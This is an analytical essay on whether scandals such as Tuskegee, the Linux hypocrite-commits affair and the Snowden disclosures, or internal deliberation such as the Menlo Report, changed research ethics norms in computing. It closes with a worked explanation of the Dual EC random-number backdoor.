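# How scandals changed ethics norms in computing research

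## What counts as a norm, a scandal and a lasting change

Computing research includes work on software, networks, cryptography, machine learning and online behavior. Like medicine and psychology, it has research ethics norms, which are shared expectations about which work is acceptable, with consequences for researchers who ignore them. Those norms shifted between about 2013 and 2020. Some cryptographers began to treat mass surveillance as their professional responsibility, AI conferences started to ask authors about the harm their papers might do, and several research groups withdrew collections of face photographs gathered from the web. These changes followed a series of public controversies: Edward Snowden's disclosure in 2013 of documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the news in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from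 about 50 million Facebook accounts, and the disputes over facial recognition from 2018 to 2020.

Many accounts treat that sequence as cause and effect. *Computer science faces an ethics crisis* (Zunger, 2018) gave a blunt version days after the Cambridge Analytica news broke. Zunger, a physicist by training and a former senior security and privacy engineer at Google, argued that every mature science had gone through a disaster that remade it. Chemistry had dynamite and poison gas, physics had Hiroshima, and medicine had the Tuskegee syphilis study and thalidomide, but computing had not yet had such a disaster. In its strong form, the claim is that scandals changed the norms, deliberation did not, and the norms would have stayed the same without the scandals.

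Zunger's own examples are a problem for the strong view. By Zunger's account, neither the three deaths caused by misprogrammed Therac-25 radiation machines nor IBM's role in the Holocaust brought computing to a reckoning. So a disaster isn't enough by itself, and anyone who holds the strong view needs to explain why only some disasters have a lasting effect.

A weaker version of the claim is that scandals speed up changes that people in the field have already proposed, or determine which of several proposals is adopted. The record from before a scandal should contain little trace of the later norm if the strong version is right. If the weaker version is right, it should contain many ignored papers, draft rules and half-enforced policies, and the response to the scandal should draw on them.

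Slow reflection sometimes does the work too. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, dates the start of computing's ethics crisis to March 2018, but Vardi's response at the time was to dismiss the idea and call for legislation instead. Vardi came round over roughly the next five years, and puts the change down to a growing anxiety about what computing was doing to society. No single event seems to have done it. (The question has a practical edge for AI safety, where some people expect a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident, to bring the precautions that argument has failed to bring.)

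### Norms, rules and scandals

A rule is a written requirement, and a field can have the rule without the norm. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out after the trial of Nazi doctors in the late 1940s, made the subject's voluntary consent essential, and American researchers knew this. But the panel that the US government later appointed to look into the Tuskegee study concluded, in the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge III*, that researchers frowned on neglecting consent in theory and frequently accepted it in practice. Journalism is closer to having the norm without the rule. Its codes have no enforcement mechanism, but *Ethics Codes*, a background paper for the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, suggests that journalists may keep each other in line by shunning.

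A scandal is a sudden public exposure of conduct that outsiders condemn and the field must answer for, even if researchers already knew about it. Internal deliberation is discussion and rule-writing that researchers start themselves, without public pressure over a particular event. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did something like this in 1953, when it began to require a committee's approval before anyone ran a study on people at its own research hospital.

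A change in ethics can show up in five places, and a scandal may reach some of them and miss the rest:

1. Public statements: what researchers and their societies say, in codes, editorials and open letters.
2. Written rules that bind somebody, such as a condition on a grant or on publication.
3. What researchers actually do.
4. Enforcement: whether anyone pays a price for breaking the rule.
5. Survival: whether people still practise or enforce the change at least five years after the event that gets the credit.

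For each of these, what matters is the difference the scandal made. A rule that was already there in the year before doesn't count.

### Tuskegee

The medical precedent that Zunger and many others cite began in 1932, when the US Public Health Service set out to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men in Macon County, Alabama. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study included 600 men, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers told them they were being treated for "bad blood", gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance, and did not obtain informed consent. To keep men in the study untreated, health officials arranged for the local draft board to leave 256 of them off its list of draftees needing treatment, according to letters from 1941 and 1942 described in the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report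 on Charge I* (1973). Penicillin was generally available by 1953 at the latest, but the study's doctors did not offer it to the men.

The Tuskegee study was known within medicine. Its doctors published results in 1936, 1946 and 1954, under titles that included the words "untreated syphilis". Peter Buxtun, who investigated venereal disease for the Public Health Service, first protested internally in 1966, according to The Clinical Times. In February 1969 the government's disease control centre convened a group, mostly of physicians, to decide whether to continue the study. They met for three hours and ten minutes and recommended continuing. Only one participant argued for treating the survivors, according to EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. In 1970 three officials of the service wrote memoranda against the study. Two recommended procedures for winding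 it down, and the third wrote that nothing still to be learned from it would prevent or cure a single infectious case.

The study went on. Buxtun then leaked the story to a journalist, who passed it to Jean Heller of the Associated Press. Heller's article appeared on 25 July 1972, and by November the government had announced the end of the study.

This is about the best evidence there is for the strong claim. Publicity ended the study in four months, after six years of internal objection had no visible effect. The case also shows how awkward the word "external" is, because Buxtun worked for the organisation that ran the study, as did the officials who wrote the memoranda. It helps to ask separately who raised the alarm (at Tuskegee, insiders) and whose reaction forced an answer (the public's).

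### What the exposure changed

Stopping one study is not the same as changing a norm, though, and the five places tell a more mixed story.

Medicine had both ethics statements and rules before 1972. The statements included the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (1964) and the American Medical Association's 1966 guidelines. In February 1966 the Surgeon General required committee review for all outside research funded by the Public Health Service, and in 1967 the service extended the requirement to its own studies. By 1973 more than 700 American institutions had such committees. Both requirements came before the federal regulations that mandate institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects. The usual account, given by Harvard Medical School, is that the Tuskegee study led to those regulations. The study itself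 fell within the scope of the 1967 rule but ran for another five years.

Practice had also begun to change. The sociologist Bernard Barber and colleagues, whose survey the panel cited, estimated that 85 percent of the committees they studied reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, including research the federal rule didn't cover. They also interviewed researchers and concluded that most held to high standards but that "a significant minority may not".

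The panel said that medicine lacked enforcement. There was no effective procedure for dealing with people who disregarded the policy, the standards were vague, and committees worked in isolation. The scandal did change enforcement. Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974 and set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which published *The Belmont Report* (1979). The report names three principles: respect for persons (in practice, informed consent), beneficence (weighing risks against benefits) and justice (fair selection of subjects). It is not itself a regulation, but federal regulations built on it, and an institution that takes federal research money without a working IRB now risks losing the money.

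That threat is real, and it occasionally applies in unexpected cases. *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) describes a team that tested a simple checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care. The checklist saved 1,500 lives in 18 months, but the team still faced penalties because it hadn't obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

The change has also lasted. Sixteen federal departments and agencies adopted a common policy, known as the Common Rule, in 1991, and the government issued a revised version in the Federal Register (2017). Compared with that, five years is a fairly lenient test of whether a change has lasted. Five years after a scandal may also be too early to look for a change, since the Belmont Report came out nearly seven years after Heller's article.

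The proposals Congress did not adopt matter as much for the weaker claim. The panel's main proposal was a permanent National Human Investigation Board, independent of the health department, with power to regulate all federally supported research on people. It also wanted insurance for injured subjects and publication of important committee decisions. In 1972 Senator Hubert Humphrey had introduced a bill for an independent board, and Senator Jacob Javits had introduced one that would mostly have written the department's existing requirements into law. Congress never created the board, and the committees that medicine already had became the centre of the system. The exposure therefore looks decisive for enforcement, but its effect on the rules was mostly to favour an option that already existed.

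### Beecher

Medical research had a whistle-blower before Tuskegee became a scandal. The historian David Rothman opens *Strangers at the Bedside* with the line "Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal", and the whistle-blower is Henry Beecher, who held the chair of anaesthesia research at Harvard. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, traces how Beecher came to play that role. In 1959 Beecher published a long scholarly article on the ethics of experiments in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and it caused little stir. In spring 1965 Beecher told journalists at a conference organised by the drug company Upjohn about eighteen studies that seemed unethical, and newspapers picked up the story. The next day two colleagues, one of them also at Harvard, held a press conference and accused Beecher of "gross and irresponsible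 exaggeration" (American College of Surgeons, 2022). The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected Beecher's new article, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966, with 22 examples and no names.

Beecher's case has elements of both deliberation and scandal. He was a prominent medical insider writing in a leading journal, which sounds like deliberation, but his argument got a hearing only after it reached the press. He raised much the same concern in 1959 and 1965 and got very different receptions. This suggests that press coverage mattered, but the comparison isn't clean because the later version also included concrete cases.

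Harkness and colleagues give Beecher's 1966 article a significant role in bringing about federal rules, but the Surgeon General's order on committee review is dated 8 February 1966, four months before the article appeared. The article therefore could not have influenced the order, though the 1965 talk and its press coverage could have. People who raise an alarm may also have little say over what the field does about it. Beecher, for example, didn't much like the remedy. He doubted that fully informed consent was obtainable and trusted a conscientious investigator more than a review committee.

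### Why computing data fell outside the system

The review boards that came out of these scandals had little to do with computing, partly because of how the federal rule defines a human subject. As the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data* explains, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who downloads a public dataset doesn't intervene or interact with anyone, and public information doesn't count as private. A study can therefore be entirely about people and still not be human-subjects research.

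Social scientists objected strongly to early drafts of the federal rule, which gave a sociologist's interview the same scrutiny as a medical experiment. The version that took effect in 1981 put most low-risk social research in an "exempt" category with very light review. The current wording, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* reproduces, covers the reuse of identifiable private information if it is publicly available, or if the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects and does not contact or re-identify them.

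Metcalf and Crawford object that this ties risk to how researchers get their data and ignores what they do with it afterwards. Their best example is a file of 173 million taxi rides that New York City released in 2013. The city had disguised the drivers' medallion numbers so badly that analysts recovered them and could work out a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One analyst showed that the pattern of stops at prayer times could be used to guess which drivers were devout Muslims. The harm came from combining records that were each fairly harmless. Some boards have noticed the problem. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* asks researchers to get in touch if merging public datasets might make individuals easier to identify.

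Habit also played a part. Metcalf and Crawford write that computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians saw themselves as working on systems and mathematics, and saw human data as material for testing the systems. Review boards largely accepted this view.

### A different course for computing codes

*Ethics Codes* contrasts computing with medicine, where codes and policies tended to follow scandals, a pattern it calls "tombstone policy". In computing, codes and policies came early. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted professional guidelines in 1972. A series of US government reports, starting in the early 1970s, identified problems that later became urgent: intrusions on privacy, the reuse of records for new purposes, and the difficulty of correcting false data.

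Through foresight, computing acquired ethics statements and a written code, but little enforcement. The ACM rewrote its code in 1992, partly because leaders thought the old one relied too heavily on punishment, which had created judicial problems, and they wanted one that would educate members instead. The new preamble promised supplementary guidelines that the society would keep up to date, but the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society could not find them. The 1992 code was still in force in the mid-2010s, and it gave no specific guidance on informed consent or third parties' access to data.

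It's also doubtful how much of the early foresight came from computing researchers. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the 1973 report that set out the principles of fair information practice, came from a government committee at the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which was then answering for the Tuskegee study. The Menlo Report of 2012 is closer to a field deliberating about its own conduct, because in it computer security researchers adapted the Belmont Report's principles to their own work.

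## Ethics rules that computing wrote for itself

If only scandals change norms, the rules that computing researchers wrote without a scandal should be weak, short-lived or both. Computing has several such rules to check, though few came from deliberation alone.

### Codes and campaigners

The professional societies' codes of ethics fit the pessimistic view best. The ACM replaced its 1992 code in 2018, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has had a code since 1974. Both ask members to contribute to society, avoid harm, act honestly and protect privacy. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) cites work by McNamara and colleagues, who found that the codes had no significant effect on professionals' decisions.

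*Shaping Ethical Computing Cultures* (Shilton, Finn and DuPont, 2021) traces Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) to a mailing list that began in 1981 at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. Its members feared nuclear war and argued that the US government and military exaggerated what computers could do, since nobody could test the software for nuclear weapons in realistic conditions. They handed out flyers at conferences, sent slideshows around the country and gave interviews, even though critics of military computing risked losing jobs and research money.

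No scandal had prompted the founding of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). But it worked by persuasion and could not penalize researchers who disagreed. Its later work was mostly in public policy. In April 1992, for example, it sued under the Freedom of Information Act over the FBI's claim that digital telephone networks were interfering with wiretaps. The case produced no evidence that technical difficulties had stopped the FBI from carrying out a wiretap by the end of that year, according to USACM (1994), the ACM's committee on US public policy. Shilton, Finn and DuPont credit CPSR with influencing many of today's internet watchdog groups, a legacy in advocacy more than in how researchers work.

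### The NSA's voluntary review

Academic cryptographers came closer to adopting binding rules for themselves, though under pressure. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) had the most advanced cryptography almost to itself. When university researchers began to publish strong encryption schemes, the agency feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or would realise how weak their existing ones were.

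Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the dispute for the US National Academies. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE from a home address, warning that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The IEEE went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. The NSA's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress anything and pointed to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone. A few months later the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. After widely reported protests, the office withdrew the order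 in June 1978.

Inman then asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to look for a compromise. In 1980 the council set up a group of nine, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had not sought security clearance for its members and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed a trial of a voluntary system instead.

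An author could send a cryptography manuscript to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The agency decided which research areas it wanted to see after consulting the technical societies. It had to return the manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore both the invitation to submit papers and the agency's advice. Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

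Contemporaries disagreed about whether the system worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers handled by 1982. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, wrote that the system had failed, and quoted a 1982 book by the writer James Bamford, which said that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Bamford was describing much the same period as Wallerstein, and "ignored" looks too strong, since Wallerstein put the whole field at a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and 46 manuscripts is a fair share of that. The NSA was still unhappy, because the system was voluntary and a single "blockbuster" paper could slip past it.

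The trial was meant to run for two years, and USACM found it still running after fourteen. By then a few authors had withheld papers at the agency's request and others had made small changes, but most researchers no longer worried about censorship. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) also describes the review as still in effect, though it relies on USACM for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is unclear when the review stopped, and it may never have formally ended. The most likely reason for its decline is that the field grew. A review that depends on courtesy suits a field where most people are colleagues, and the NSA was already worried in 1982 about the newcomers private companies were bringing in.

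This change lasted by the five-year test, though it was not binding. It also did not come purely from deliberation within the field, because the researchers were negotiating with an agency that believed arms export rules already allowed it to block their papers. The agency believed this even though the Justice Department had advised in 1978 that using the rules that way was unconstitutional.

### The disputes behind the Menlo Report

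Computer security researchers quarrelled repeatedly over research ethics in the 2000s. In 2007 one group showed that it could undo the anonymisation of network records that another group had shared, and the second group published a rebuke. Legal scholars warned that year that recording network traffic for research might break US wiretap law. In 2008 researchers took over part of a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, to study how spam makes money. Others recorded traffic on Tor, a network people use to stay anonymous. By 2009 security researchers were arguing in print over whether infiltrating a botnet was ever acceptable.

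The problem fell hardest on program committees, the panels of researchers who choose papers for conferences, where most of the important work in computer science appears. *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) quotes a committee member who described papers that were good technically but "a little squirrely", with no guidelines for handling them. University review boards were little help, because some told researchers that network studies were outside their remit and others approved work that may have been illegal.

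The US Department of Homeland Security had its own interest in research ethics because it ran PREDICT, a programme that gave security researchers access to large sets of real network traffic, some of it sensitive. From 2009 a programme officer there organised ethics workshops a day before or after PREDICT's regular meetings, so that researchers already coming to those could attend. About 50 people took part at first, some 40 of them computer scientists. The group met ten to twelve times up to 2011, and the final list has 15 authors and working group members. Most were volunteers, although the department paid two lead authors for part of their time.

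The Menlo Report thus came out of government-sponsored deliberation, and the sponsor's network determined who took part. The group included lawyers, one of them from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group then fighting the department over surveillance law. The organisers approached ethicists, but none volunteered, and no social scientists or members of the public helped with the drafting. Researchers whose studies had caused the trouble were also absent, which some of the authors thought let the group avoid the hardest questions.

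### What the Menlo Report asked for

The Menlo Report kept the Belmont Report's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under respect for persons, it asked researchers to consider computer systems and data whose use affects people who aren't ordinary research subjects. Its main step was to treat data about networks as data about people. Some participants in the working group objected that they worked only with bytes. Another member replied that a medical researcher could just as well claim to work only with blood samples.

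The fourth principle was a compromise. Some authors thought that treating network data as human data would bring burdensome regulation when existing law was enough, and an explicit duty to respect the law partly satisfied them. But the law and the public interest can conflict, and the report left individual researchers, committees and review boards to resolve such conflicts. The report also kept Belmont's focus on harm to individuals, which fits security research badly. One author pointed out that criminals, unlike cancer, read research papers and change their behaviour.

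Finn and Shilton found that the authors largely agreed that no single catastrophe had prompted the report. "We are not infecting people with syphilis," one of them said. But another recalled that the group was working to avoid mistakes that would set off a crisis and bring in regulation from above. Fear of a future scandal was therefore part of the motivation. Computing researchers knew what Tuskegee had led to in medicine, and a field without such an example might not have bothered to write a report like this.

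The department published a draft in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in December 2011 and received 16 comments. It published the final report in 2012 and a companion with 20 case studies in 2013. Publication in the Register was the first step towards a federal rule, but the department never completed the process. The report therefore had principles and examples but no way to enforce them, much like the ACM's 1992 code.

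Finn and Shilton contacted all 15 of the report's authors, heard back from 12 and interviewed 11 in 2018. (Shilton, Finn and DuPont count 12 interviews.) Most of the researchers among the interviewees regretted that there had been so little money and staff to promote the report. One said that the security community still had not come together over ethics. Another considered it a clear victory that some conferences now required ethics statements.

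By the time the two scholars went back to check quotations, several authors had noticed conferences requiring ethics statements and citing Menlo, Shilton told Robinson (2023) in *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research*. Shilton still doubted that most computing researchers had heard of the report. It had influence because its authors were prominent researchers who sat on the committees that wrote the conference rules.

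The Internet Measurement Conference told authors to consider ethical standards in 2009, three years before the Menlo Report came out, and two future Menlo authors were on its committee. A conference on usable security began asking in 2011 whether authors had review board approval. These early rules may owe less to the report than to the small group of people who also produced it.

### From one sentence to a compulsory section

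The broader field moved more slowly. Hantke, Dralle and colleagues (2026) give the best record in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study of the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). They coded 99 calls for papers, the oldest from 1998, along with 12 messages from conference chairs and 37 review forms. They also searched the conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms common in ethics discussions, and interviewed 20 researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. Ten were junior and ten were senior, and most of the senior researchers had chaired a program or ethics committee.

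| Conference | First ethics wording in a call for papers | Who handles ethical concerns, early 2026 | Papers using ethics terms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee, since 2022 | 28.3% |
| NDSS | 2015 | Ethics committee | 20.7% |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | 2017 | Ethics committee, since 2022 | 23.0% |
| ACM CCS | 2017 | Chairs of each research track | 16.5% |

The years in the table are conference years. Some accounts date the USENIX Security rule to 2012 because the call for the 2013 meeting was issued that year. Finn and Shilton date the NDSS rule a year later than Hantke and colleagues do. Under the USENIX rule, which was a single sentence, authors whose experiments involved human subjects, or who analysed non-public data derived from human subjects, should disclose whether an ethics review had taken place and what they had done to treat participants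 ethically.

A rule of that kind doesn't help when researchers don't think their study involves human subjects. Encore, a 2015 project by Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, measured web censorship by making ordinary users' browsers request pages that might be blocked. Critics worried that these requests could endanger users in repressive countries. The conference published the paper with a public statement of concern on its first page. Researchers still disagree about that decision. One program chair told Hantke and colleagues that the statement discourages others from doing such work, while other senior researchers thought that publishing the paper this way set a bad precedent and that copies posted elsewhere tend to lose the statement.

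In the second, more damaging case, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. They sent deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, without asking them first. The IEEE symposium accepted the paper for 2021. During peer review, the researchers had followed advice to consult their university's review board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The Linux developers disagreed, called the work a bad-faith breach of trust and banned the university from contributing. The researchers withdrew the paper.

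The outsiders in this case, in the sense used for Tuskegee, were the kernel developers. The researchers had used their time and trust, and their reaction forced a response. The scandal was small and the public hardly noticed it, but the conferences responded within a year. In 2022 the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, and NDSS later did the same. The first USENIX committee was a semi-formal group of 15 experienced reviewers. Typically, a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members question the authors through the submission system, and the committee makes a recommendation, but only the program chairs can reject the paper.

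USENIX Security went further in 2025, requiring an ethics section in every paper and allowing an extra page for it. The conference rejected over 20 percent of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. The ACM's codes never had this kind of enforcement, though much of it penalized authors for not reading the instructions. "Almost anyone I've talked to hates it," one program chair told Hantke and colleagues. More than half of the interviewees nonetheless said that writing such sections helped them think, and one said the 2025 rules had made them consider ethics more than any other conference had. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or using language models to write the section.

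### How much the incidents did

Ethics terms were largely absent from security papers until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3 percent of papers at the four conferences. The rise started in the early 2010s, before Encore and long before the Linux patches, which is modest evidence that deliberation contributed to the change. Hantke and colleagues caution that the growth may partly reflect a larger share of papers from subfields that always discussed ethics, such as research on how people use security tools, and that keyword counts can't be tied to particular events.

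Word counts also show little about what researchers wrote. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers from the same four conferences in 2024 and interviewed 24 security researchers. They recorded whether each paper mentioned ethics, had a separate section for it, and covered matters that Menlo's principles raise, such as informed consent or the balance of risks and benefits. Papers reported review board approval, protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities (telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it). They rarely weighed harms against benefits, which Menlo asks for under beneficence. Researchers had learned to report steps that an outsider can check, but were much less used to explaining their own judgements.

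The evidence that scandals changed ethics norms is strongest for program committees. Nine of Hantke and colleagues' 20 interviewees named the Linux paper when explaining why ethics had become a formal part of reviewing, more than named any other paper. None of the four conferences mentioned the Menlo Report in a call for papers until the IEEE symposium did in 2022, ten years after the report was published and one year after the Linux scandal. By 2025 NDSS and USENIX Security had cited it as well. The report came from deliberation, but the committees did not take it up until a scandal gave them a reason to, which is consistent with the weaker version of the claim that scandals changed the norms.

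The Linux affair may be only part of the reason for these changes. One senior interviewee called it merely "a catalyst" and pointed to a wider rise in ethical sensitivity after the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests. Five interviewees attributed the formal procedures to growth. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020, and a committee that once discussed every paper in one room can no longer do so. The scandal also did not lead every conference to create a central ethics committee. CCS had no plans for one in early 2026, while USENIX Security created one even though a different conference had accepted the Linux paper. Without the scandal, some committees would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps a few years later and with less agreement about why they were needed.

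It is uncertain how well these rules and committees will last. The 2013 disclosure rule has lasted well over five years, and the committees were still working in 2026, five years after the Linux paper. But the Department of Homeland Security has marked the Menlo Report as archived without replacing it, so conferences now direct authors to a document that its sponsor no longer maintains. Half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees complained that the conferences' own guidelines changed every year. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another.

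The compulsory ethics section of 2025 is harder to trace to any one event, since it came four years after the Linux affair. One interviewee explained the requirement by saying that the papers with the worst problems are "the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable", which describes that affair rather well. The Minnesota researchers and their review board had both concluded that no human subjects were involved. The Menlo Report had addressed that mistake in 2012, when it asked researchers to think about people whom a study affects without enrolling them.

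## The Snowden documents and the security standards of the internet

Unlike the Linux affair, the Snowden disclosures were world news. On 6 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first article drawn from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied and passed to journalists. Some of the documents described how the agency collected data in bulk, using secret court orders, secret agreements to receive data on the source, destination and timing of communications, and taps on communication lines. At the time most web traffic and most email between servers was unencrypted, so a tap was enough to read it.

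On 5 September *The New York Times*, *ProPublica* and *The Guardian* reported on other documents, which described the SIGINT Enabling Project, an NSA programme to weaken encryption products and the standards behind them. The *Times* wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sets security standards for US federal agencies, and much of industry also follows them.

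Many specialists had assumed something like this was going on. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) contains four participants' recollections. One of them, the security writer Bruce Schneier, had read some of the documents in Rio de Janeiro in 2013. He wrote that little in them was a real surprise, but that seeing the details confirmed made a big difference. The 2006 standard is a good test of that remark, because researchers had already published their suspicions about it, with the mathematics.

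### How Dual EC works

Encryption software needs random numbers for its secret keys. Computers have little true randomness, so a program called a pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. Each round, it updates a secret internal state and computes an output from it. Security protocols use some outputs as keys and send others unencrypted as one-time labels. Anyone who could work out the state from a public output could predict all the later outputs, including the keys.

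The generator in the 2006 standard, Dual EC, uses an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number much as hours wrap around at twelve. Two points can be added to give a third, and 3Q means Q + Q + Q. Computing sQ from a number s and a point Q is quick, but the system is secure only if nobody can recover s from Q and sQ.

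The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If x(·) stands for the first coordinate of a point, then each round, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain it, has three steps:

1. Update the state from s₀ to s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. Compute r₁ = x(s₁Q).
3. Drop the top 16 of the 256 bits of r₁ and output the other 30 bytes.

The next round starts with s₂ = x(s₁P), and so on.

Because the number of points on the curve is prime, there is always some number d with P = dQ. An outsider can't feasibly compute d, but whoever chose the points could have known it from the start. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains how to do this by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP, and computing d as the inverse of e.

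Now suppose an eavesdropper knows d and sees all of r₁. The curve equation gives the second coordinate that goes with r₁, and therefore the point R = s₁Q. The eavesdropper doesn't know s₁ and doesn't need it. Multiplying by d gives

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P,

and the first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the next state.

For example, suppose the generator uses the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with arithmetic modulo 17. Let Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10, 6). The generator starts from state 8 and outputs the whole first coordinate.

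| Round | Secret state s | sQ | Output | sP | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | (13, 7) | 13 | (9, 16) | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | (7, 6) | 7 | (13, 7) | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | (16, 4) | 16 | (5, 1) | 5 |

The eavesdropper sees only the first output, 13. Putting x = 13 into the equation gives y² = 15, so y is 7 or 10. With R = (13, 7), 3R is (9, 16), and the first coordinate, 9, is the generator's next state. (The other choice, (13, 10), leads to (9, 1), which gives the same state.) From 9 the eavesdropper can compute the generator's next two outputs, 7 and 16. Anyone could find d on this curve by trying 18 values, but the real curve has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points, which is too many to try.

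Dropping 16 bits barely slows the attack, because there are only 65,536 ways to fill them in. Only about half of these correspond to points on the curve, and the next few bytes of output are enough to identify the right one. Shumow and Ferguson tested this in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time.

### Six years in which nothing happened

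Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented those slides in August 2007 at Crypto, the annual cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They didn't know how the designers had chosen Q, so they couldn't tell whether anyone held the secret number. They also suggested two repairs, dropping about half of the output bits and generating a fresh random Q for each use. That November, Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience in a *Wired* article, which he also posted as *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007), and advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

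People inside the standards process had known for longer. In October 2004 NIST's John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said it could have been generated in a way that made it much harder for anyone to know d, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Two Certicom employees had found the attack by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it that year to the American standards committee working on the same generator. In the spring of 2006, before NIST issued its standard, academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed separately that the generator's output was measurably biased, which is a serious defect even without a back door.

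NIST published the standard, including Dual EC, in June 2006. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and products that used such points could not get federal certification. In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm in a way that helped a potential attacker. Some software mixes fresh data into the state before each request, and under the 2006 version this often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revision restored the link by adding a state update at the end of each request. The official reason was to limit the damage if somebody stole the current state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and more efficient way to do that, which would not have repaired the back door.

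After the *Wired* article, NIST wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm. Cryptographers seem to have thought this hardly mattered. Bernstein and colleagues write that the public cryptographic community considered Dual EC dead by the end of 2007. But it was in dozens of commercial software libraries, and it was the default random number generator in BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. The experts agreed on what was acceptable practice, but they had no way to impose that judgement on the standard or on the companies that followed it.

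It is fair to ask how much the documents proved about Dual EC. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, another of the four participants, notes that the published reports didn't name the algorithm or explain the purpose of the tampering. But the *Times* described a 2006 standard with a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers discovered in 2007, and only Dual EC fits that description. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds d, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for Johnson's email, which became public in 2014.

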